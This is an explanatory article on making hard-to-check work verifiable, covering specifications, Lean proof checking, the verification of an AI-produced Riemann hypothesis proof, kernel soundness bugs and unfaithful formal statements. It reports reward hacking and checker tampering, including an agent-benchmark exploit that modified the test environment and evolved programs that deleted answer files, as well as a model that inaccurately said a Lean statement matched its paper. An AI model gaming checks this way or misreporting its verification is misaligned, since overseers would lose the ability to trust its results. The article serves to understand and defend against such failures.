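# Formalization as a Way to Make Hard-to-Verify Work Checkable

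## What it means to make a fuzzy task checkable

Formalization means restating a task or a claim precisely enough for a machine to check the result. Mathematicians formalize when they write a theorem and its proof as code in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step of the argument. Programmers formalize when they write down exact conditions that a program's output must meet. Forecasters do something similar when they give a loose question about the future a deadline and written rules for settling it. These practices are older than today's AI systems, but AI has made them more pressing. The Microsoft researcher Shuvendu Lahiri (2026) observes in *Intent Formalization* that AI now generates code faster than people can review it. Checks that need no human reader are one way to keep up.

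Much valuable work is fuzzy, meaning that only informed opinion can judge the results because no agreed procedure exists for scoring them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Proving a mathematical result is crisp because experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it, while working out what a research paper implies is fuzzy because reasonable experts may differ. A fuzzy task can still be easy. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down what makes the answer right. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when people's judgment of them is unreliable.

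Bowkis and colleagues also put writing experiment code at the crisp end. That is fair only once somebody has decided what the code should do.

### Intent, specification and result

The intent is what the person who set the task wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is a precise statement that the result must satisfy. The result is the work produced, such as a proof or a program. The checker is a program or fixed procedure that compares the result with the specification and accepts or rejects the result.

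*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, defines a checker mathematically. Let X be a set of problems and Y a set of candidate solutions, and let R contain every pair (x, y) in which y is a valid solution to x. A checker is a procedure that always stops and returns 1 if (x, y) is in R and 0 otherwise. Checking a proof in a system like Lean is a special case.

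The definition takes R as given, but in practice a person has to write it down and may not write what they meant. Call the written version S, and let U be the set of pairs the person would be happy with. A flawless checker for S can still fail that person by accepting unwanted results, which are in S but not in U, or by rejecting good ones, which are in U but not in S.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) deals with code for Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. Its specifications should accept every program that meets the user's intent, but they will probably also accept some that don't. Neither the user's request nor the specification can show which programs those are, because any requirement the user spelled out would presumably already be in the specification. An AI model can compare the two and guess what is missing, perhaps correctly,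 but its guess is still an opinion about what the user meant. As Lahiri stresses, only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, meaning that no item is larger than the one after it. Given 3, 1, 2, a correct program returns 1, 2, 3 and passes. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also passes, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. So does a program that always returns a list containing only the number 7.

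Something very similar happened with GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolution. GenProg makes many altered copies of a program, favours the copies that pass the most tests, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories of evolved programs and simulated creatures that surprised them. In one, MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that measured only whether the output was in order. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which passed the tests. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, treat this as a permanent limitation of working with tests. A set of tests specifies only part of what a program should do, so some program will always pass the tests without doing the rest.

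The sorting specification needs a second clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The empty list then fails unless the input was empty, and the lone 7 fails as well. For plain numbers, the two clauses together allow exactly one output for each input, so they fully specify the output.

A formal specification can leave out requirements that matter. Suppose a specification for sorting a list has two clauses, that the output is in ascending order and that it contains exactly the same items as the input. A program could satisfy both by trying every ordering of the list until it found an ascending one. A computer can manage this for ten items, which have 3,628,800 orderings, but twenty items have about 2.4 quintillion. The program would be unusable, yet it would meet the specification because neither clause mentions speed. The clauses also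 don't say how to order ties. If the program sorts customer records by age, either of two forty-year-olds could come first, which matters to someone who had already arranged the records by surname. Anyone who notices one of these omissions can write a clause for it, but the checker won't show that a clause is missing, because it only compares the output with the clauses it has.

### Why checkers matter for AI

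A loose specification does less harm when a person follows it than when an automated search does. A programmer asked to "make sure the output is in order" would not return an empty list, even though an empty list technically qualifies. Lehman and colleagues make this point about GenProg's tests, which people had written with human programmers in mind. An automated search lacks a programmer's background understanding and may try thousands of variants, so it is far more likely to find a gap in the specification.

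A good checker is useful because it can score any number of attempts with little effort for each. Developers use this in training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes the basic method as sampling many attempts, keeping those the checker accepts, and reinforcing them, which means adjusting the model to produce more like them. A checker is equally useful for accepting finished work. If a model needs 10,000 attempts to find a proof, the 9,999 failures use computing time, but no one has to read them.

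AI systems that rewrite their own code or tools depend on checkers in the same way, since each round keeps the versions that scored well. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe two resulting problems in *Veritas*. Most tasks from real-world use come without a checker, and these systems cannot use them until someone writes one, which is slow and expensive. If the checker has a flaw, the system gets better at exploiting it, which researchers call reward hacking.

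Even with a sound specification, a checker can fail if the system it checks can tamper with it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, without solving a single task. The official checker ran its tests in an environment that the agent could modify, then accepted the output. Lehman and colleagues describe an older case in which an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the test gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. Specifying the desired output in more detail would not have helped in either case.

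### Wei's conditions for a verifiable task

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei asks which tasks suit this kind of training. He begins with the fact that checking a solution can be much easier or much harder than producing one. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

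*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models did both the solving and the checking. The models were better at checking, relative to their skill at solving, on Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems and 3SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. No known method solves every large Sudoku or 3SAT puzzle quickly, but checking a proposed answer is always quick. Checking has no comparable advantage over solving when the task is to multiply two matrices.

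Wei then lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, where a plain pass or fail would treat many of them alike.

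The ascending-order rule for sorting does well on speed and scale, and people would agree on whether a given list ascends. It does badly on Wei's fourth condition, because the verdict doesn't reliably show whether the program sorts. A gap between intent and specification shows up in Wei's scheme as a failure of this condition, and it can greatly increase the number of attempts needed. Suppose a checker's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true quality of the attempts, and someone picks the top scorer out of many. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* derives that this checker needs about N^(1/ρ²) attempts to match what a perfect checker gets from N. The exponent can be recovered by assuming that quality follows a bell curve. The best of N attempts then lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and the imperfect checker delivers only ρ times the gain, so it needs M attempts,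 where ρ² ln M = ln N. At a correlation of 0.5, it needs about ten thousand attempts to match a perfect checker's ten.

Even that calculation assumes that the correlation holds among the top scorers, where a search concentrates. In the paper's experiments on program writing, the relative soundness of checkers that were trained models fell from 0.94 to 0.32 under selection for top scores, while a sound checker kept picking better programs as the number of attempts grew.

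The first condition, objective truth, sets a different kind of limit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate where the people who judge answers irreducibly disagree. If half of the judges would accept an answer and half would reject it, any fixed verdict contradicts half of them. A specification can still make the task checkable by stipulating one reading, but the result may not be the task that the other half had in mind.

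The fifth condition is the least strict. Most AI benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging the results over many problems gives a graded score.

Preparation can change these properties and make a task easier to check, which may be Wei's most useful observation for formalization. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to check with the answer key. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of test cases, prepared in advance, makes it quick to check. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones helps, but a checker still has to look up an obscure name. Formalization is the same kind of preparation on a larger scale, in which someone works hard on the statement once and every later check takes little effort.

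Writing the statement still takes work, however. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort in AI-assisted work, and in its model even perfect automatic checking does not reduce the effort of specifying new work. Someone who can recognise a correct output may still not know what to ask for. This result follows from the model's assumptions rather than from measurement, but the sorting example is consistent with it, because a faster checker would not have supplied the missing clause.

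Wei draws what he calls verifier's law from the five conditions. It says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei plausibly argues that training goes fastest when a model can take many steps with a clear signal at each one. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But he also notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they meet the first four conditions, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law also gives no units for "proportional", and any failure can be explained away by saying that the task was not "possible to solve". It is best taken as a reasonable conjecture about training, and it does not guarantee that making a task verifiable will preserve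 the task's meaning.

### Four methods

Four methods of formalization differ in what a person has to write, what does the checking, and how much of the work the check covers.

| Method | What someone writes down | What does the checking | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A mathematical statement and its proof, as code in Lean | The kernel, a small program that checks every step | All cases the statement applies to |
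| Program specification | Exact conditions on a program's output | A program verifier or proof assistant | All possible inputs |
| Property-based test | A general rule that the output should obey | A test runner that generates inputs and tries the program on them | A sample of inputs |
| Forecast question | A question with a deadline and resolution criteria, the rules for settling it | A resolver: the person, group or program that applies the rules | One future event |

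The two-clause rule for sorting could serve as either a program specification or a property-based test. For the specification, the verifier has to prove that both clauses hold for every list. The test runner might instead generate a hundred random lists, sort each one and look for a violation. The test would miss a bug that appears only in lists longer than any of those hundred, but it takes minutes to write, while the proof may take much longer.

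The answer to a forecast question depends on future events. "Will the economy recover?" is too vague to check, but it can be replaced with "Will the national statistics office report growth above 2% for next year?" if someone decides that growth above 2% is a fair stand-in for recovery. Whoever resolves the question must still wait for the office to publish its figure, which may take more than a year, compared with Wei's few seconds.

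## How a formal proof is checked, and how far the check can be trusted

Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean, a proof assistant, at Microsoft in 2013. Its users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that any new proof can build on. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors.

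### A theorem of a few lines

One of the shortest possible theorems in Lean appears in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The theorem is named `one_plus_one`. Its statement, 1 + 1 = 2, is between the colon and `:=`, and its proof comes after `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean computes both sides, gets 2 each time, and accepts the proof.

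A slightly longer theorem starts from an assumption:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

In words, if h is a proof of "p and q", for any propositions p and q, then "q and p" is also true. The proof on the second line splits h into a proof of p and a proof of q, then combines them in the opposite order.

Lean checks this proof in much the same way that other programming languages check types. A type specifies what kind of thing a value is, such as a number or a piece of text, and many languages reject a program that supplies text where it needs a number. In Lean, statements are types too, and a proof is a value whose type is the statement it proves. A proof of "q and p" is a pair: a proof of q followed by a proof of p. `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, so putting them in that order gives a pair of the required type. If the author had forgotten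 to swap them, the proof of p would have come first, and Lean would have rejected the theorem.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every piece of a proof in this way and decides whether Lean accepts the proof. Mathematicians rarely write the pieces by hand. They mostly use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof and assemble it, and increasingly they use AI. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Cameron Freer, describes this division between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs as a natural fit for mathematical reasoning with AI.

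The `swap` theorem needs only Lean's basic rules, but most mathematics also needs axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, lets mathematicians pick a member of any nonempty collection without specifying which one. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. It also reveals whether any part of the proof is unfinished. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof, Lean gives a warning and continues, but an extra axiom appears in the list.

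Someone who accepts the axioms and trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. They can skip the proof, even if it is very long and its author made mistakes along the way. Fermat's Last Theorem is an example. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and in August 2026 a team of agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude formalized the proof in Lean in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. For comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines.

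The excerpts that Anthropic published from Claude's reasoning include some mistakes. On the third day, one agent planned a step that relied on a claim about the denominators of certain series, but another agent pointed out that the claim was false. On the eighth day, Claude misremembered a number in a test case and then corrected itself. The kernel would have rejected any proof that depended on such a mistake even if no agent had noticed it, so mistakes could waste time but could not make the final theorem false. The intermediate theorems don't need special scrutiny either. Claude proved several famous results only in the special cases that the argument required, and those cases are enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

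### Testing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" zeros. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on the error in estimating how many primes lie below a given number.

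On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Checking a major proof usually takes months (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

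The communities worked from a list of questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes Buzzard's list as four questions: does the Lean statement mean the same as the informal theorem, does the code compile, does it prove the intended theorem, and does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

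Most Lean users don't go to this trouble. In everyday work they look for the two blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once Lean has accepted it. The official Lean Language Reference's guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends stricter checks for a proof that may be "malicious", meaning that its code is written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. The guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. The concern is that a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it and could interfere with the check.

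When Lean compiles a proof, it processes each file and passes the theorems to the kernel. A clean compile rules out missing files, broken code and steps that don't follow. Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code, his machine quickly ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

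The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland also compared the compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte, which ruled out a doctored library. Dozens of other people compiled the code and produced the same raw proof.

A clean compile shows that the code proves something, but a theorem named `riemannHypothesis` could state anything. To check that the proof is of the intended statement, someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file containing the statement with its proof left blank, and a tool called comparator compares it with the "solution" file that contains the proof. According to the tool's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer,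 and then checks that they agree on every definition the statement uses. Those definitions matter as much as the wording, because someone could copy the hypothesis exactly but redefine the zeta function as something with zeros that are easy to find.

For the Riemann proof, the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the challenge file.

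Neither tool could show that the challenge file expressed Riemann's idea, but mathematicians had dealt with that question before the proof existed. Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted carefully. It is a short statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on) nor 1, where the ordinary zeta function has no value, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in a minute. Because the definition came before the proof, nobody could have written it to suit the proof, and nobody had to judge a new one in a hurry. Few open problems are so well prepared. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

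The release's five main theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and the same claim for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland listed the axioms that all five depend on and found only the three standard ones. This ruled out any use of `sorry` and any extra axiom, such as one asserting the result to be proved.

**Checking an exported copy.** The last test guards against faults in the kernel and interference with it. A program writes out the definitions, statements and proofs as plain data, without the code that produced them. Checkers can then read this copy without running any of the proof author's code. The copy for the Riemann proof was about 62 gigabytes.

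Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, accepted the copy after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, accepted all of the copy's roughly 1.5 million declarations in just over three minutes on 64 threads. A third, lean4lean, checked the compiled files instead. It timed out on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean "declined" the proof, which means they could not process it, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. This is not evidence of a mistake in the proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that both programs had accepted the proof, as had Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers.

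Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein tested this version at the University of Waterloo and reported the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The short version's five statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to judge again what they meant. Six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run.

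### When the checker is wrong

All of these tests rely on the checker, which could fail if its logic is flawed or the program implementing it has a bug.

There is good reason to trust Lean's logic. Lean uses type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in the 1900s to keep paradoxes out of mathematics. Most mathematicians are more used to set theory, so Hales reassures them by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory with some added axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory, which would concern even mathematicians who have never used Lean.

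A proof checker is a program, and it can have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false. A single false result could then be used to prove any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in its kernel within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release note for the fix, says that exploiting this bug required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already get false proofs accepted in more direct ways, and the bug did not affect comparator.

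The second bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted.

Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the bug was in the code for nested inductive types. These are data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For some unusual definitions of this kind, the kernel dropped part of the definition before checking it, so the dropped part could contain nonsense. The exploit also got past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2*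 (2026).

The false proof also got past nanoda, the main independent checker, by exploiting a different bug alongside the one in the official kernel. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep their checkers up to date. A second checker adds little protection where it copies the first. The lean4lean checker, for example, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over the kernel's treatment of inductive types.

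In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) criticizes Lean's design. Paulson works on Isabelle, another proof assistant, which he says has had soundness bugs too. Lean stores each proof as a large object so that other programs can check it again. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers a design that Robin Milner worked out half a century ago, in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create a theorem, so there is no need to store the proof. He also suspects that storing proofs leads designers to put so much into the kernel.

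Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence in favour of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one the AI found. Paulson could reply that people had gone looking for these bugs, and that no independent checker has yet saved anyone from a false theorem they believed. Still, the result shows that a second checker can catch mistakes the kernel misses. The Riemann proof's 62-gigabyte file is unwieldy, but it allowed people with no connection to Anthropic to check the proof with programs they chose themselves. Paulson's worry about the size of the kernel is harder to dismiss, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of complicated feature he would rather keep out.

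A third failure was outside the kernel. In September, the security company Trail of Bits produced a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's blue check marks. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the failure to a function that cuts pieces out of text. Lean can evaluate such a function by following its logical definition or by running a faster compiled version, and the two are supposed to agree. Given an extremely large position in the text, this function returned nothing by the first method and the whole text by the second. A proof that used both methods could derive a contradiction, and from that it could prove any statement.

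The axiom list showed that the false Fermat proof relied on compiled code. Such a proof has to assume that the compiler is right, and Lean records this assumption as an additional axiom. For the false proof, `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1, which had the fault, but this gives no reason to doubt the proof, because its theorems depend only on the three standard axioms and so make no use of compiled evaluation.

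### Repairs

The Lean developers patch bugs quickly. They pushed a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after receiving the report. They merged a fix for the worst part of the text-cutting fault in about three hours and dealt with the rest within five days. But they can patch a bug only after someone finds it, and the patch protects only the people who install it.

Running a proof through more checkers gives broader protection. Since October, Lean has shipped with four checkers besides its own kernel, and a single command runs a project through all of them. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, asks users to report any disagreement between checkers, because it means at least one of them has a bug or a gap. The Lean developers also run a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 checkers by December and tests each one on both valid and bogus proofs. For instance,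 the experimental checker on the site's *sonanoda* page accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 bogus ones. The second score matters more for trust, because accepting a bogus proof is dangerous, while rejecting a valid one is a nuisance. Even a perfect score covers only the bogus proofs that somebody thought to include.

To cover all the others, someone has to prove that the checker itself is correct. Con-leche is the first Lean checker written in Lean to come with such a proof. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model matches each statement with a set and each proof with a member of that set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept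 a proof of one. Con-leche is still fast enough to check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

The guarantee assumes that the official Lean kernel correctly checked the proof about con-leche, even though con-leche exists partly because that kernel had bugs. A kernel bug would undermine the guarantee only if the proof happened to depend on it, which seems unlikely when no one was trying to exploit one. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

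Con-leche's proof covers its source code but not the compiler that turns that code into a runnable program, and the compiler may have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to contain the same bug, so agreement between the two programs is strong evidence that neither compiler has caused a false result.

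Size may become the bigger problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and he says the current method of exporting a proof and checking it with an external program does not scale that far.

These precautions would matter most if AI systems turned to reward hacking, since exploiting a soundness bug could take much less work than finding a proof. Slides by de Moura quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors". The danger seems to be hypothetical so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. That is one developer's experience, though he is well placed to hear of such cases. It is also better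 evidence of what AI agents have been inclined to do than of what they can do, since people who asked AI to look for bugs in Lean's kernel soon had several to fix.

### A valid proof without an explanation

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis showed in about a day that the hypothesis is true, but has been little help in understanding why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

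Alpöge first said there was no paper because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). No one would read a paper of either length. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with three AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and does not yet prove any of them outright, though the Lean proof behind it is complete.

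In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that Alpöge's code therefore falls short of being one. They have a case about what mathematicians were asking for, though they give no reason to doubt the hypothesis itself. Lean checks a proof against a statement, and no statement in Mathlib requires that a reader learn something from the proof. Mathematicians still have to read an explanation to settle the fuzzy question of whether it is good.

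Tao expects this work to become a larger part of the profession. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he urged mathematicians to value being first to prove a result less and "proof digestion" more, which includes explaining the result and eventually finding the right proof. There is an audience for this work, since hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 for a talk on the Riemann proof by the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

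## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog includes a two-line Lean definition named after Fermat's Last Theorem. The second line is the statement:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the Lean statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, so the statement also needs a condition that a, b and c are greater than 0. Lean would reject any attempt to prove the statement as written, but it still compiles it, because mathematicians have to be able to write a statement down before they know whether it is true.

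A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal statement it stands for. Faithfulness has become a pressing problem with autoformalization, in which AI translates informal mathematics into a formal language. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks called autoformalization. In the easier one, someone has already written a correct formal statement, and the AI only has to supply a proof, which the kernel can check. In the harder one, the AI also translates the statements and definitions, and the kernel cannot check whether the translations mean what the author meant.

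### How statements go wrong

The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem leaves out a condition, and one of the extra cases it then covers is a counterexample. Sometimes an omission does no harm. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. One collection included a textbook exercise about vector spaces without its assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The auditors call that assumption essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's axioms, so the Lean version is true and more general than the textbook's.

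A statement becomes easier to prove if it gains a condition, because it then covers fewer cases, or if it loses part of its conclusion. One problem in the audit asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version contained only the inequality. At worst, the conditions contradict each other, and the statement is vacuous, or true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. This happened with a problem about repeating patterns, which assumed that N was the shortest period of a sequence. Under the Lean version's definitions, a shorter period always existed, so no sequence met the assumption and the proof was trivial.

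Definitions can make a formal statement wrong even when every condition is present. Functions in Lean return a value for every input, including inputs that most mathematicians would call meaningless. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A matrix with no inverse gets the zero matrix as its "inverse". *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI translation that became false because of this last convention. The textbook says that if a nonempty set of matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. It takes for granted that the matrices have inverses. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix is closed under both, but does not contain the identity.

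The source can also be wrong. One problem in the audit swaps two variables in its formula for an equation's solutions, so a faithful translation is false. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as printed or had lost context during extraction. A translator who corrects such a statement without noting the change improves the mathematics but makes the translation less faithful.

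Programs can find some of these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote several such programs and ran them on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them Lean could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the conditions contradict each other. The versions overlap and many warnings are only suspicions, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero, so the total is not an error rate. The programs also can't detect when a statement is true and provable but differs from the one in the source.

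### What OpenAI's Lean code proves

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that of the 290 theorems with code, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this formalization an impressive achievement, but it does not mean that Lean has checked the proof of the conjecture.

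A smaller omission is harder to spot. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used AI to review 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects. In one project, the paper proves that there is a two-dimensional shape, built from finitely many points, edges and triangles, with a particular combination of properties. The Lean statement omits the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional, so a higher-dimensional shape with those properties would also satisfy it. OpenAI's notes on the code disclose this, but when the researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra access to the whole project, it reported that the Lean statement matched the paper. The review is preliminary and mostly compared the code with the code's own comments and documentation, so it gives no reliable count of mismatches in the release.

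The papers for OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, posted in December, also claim more than Lean checked. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the papers say there are infinitely many.

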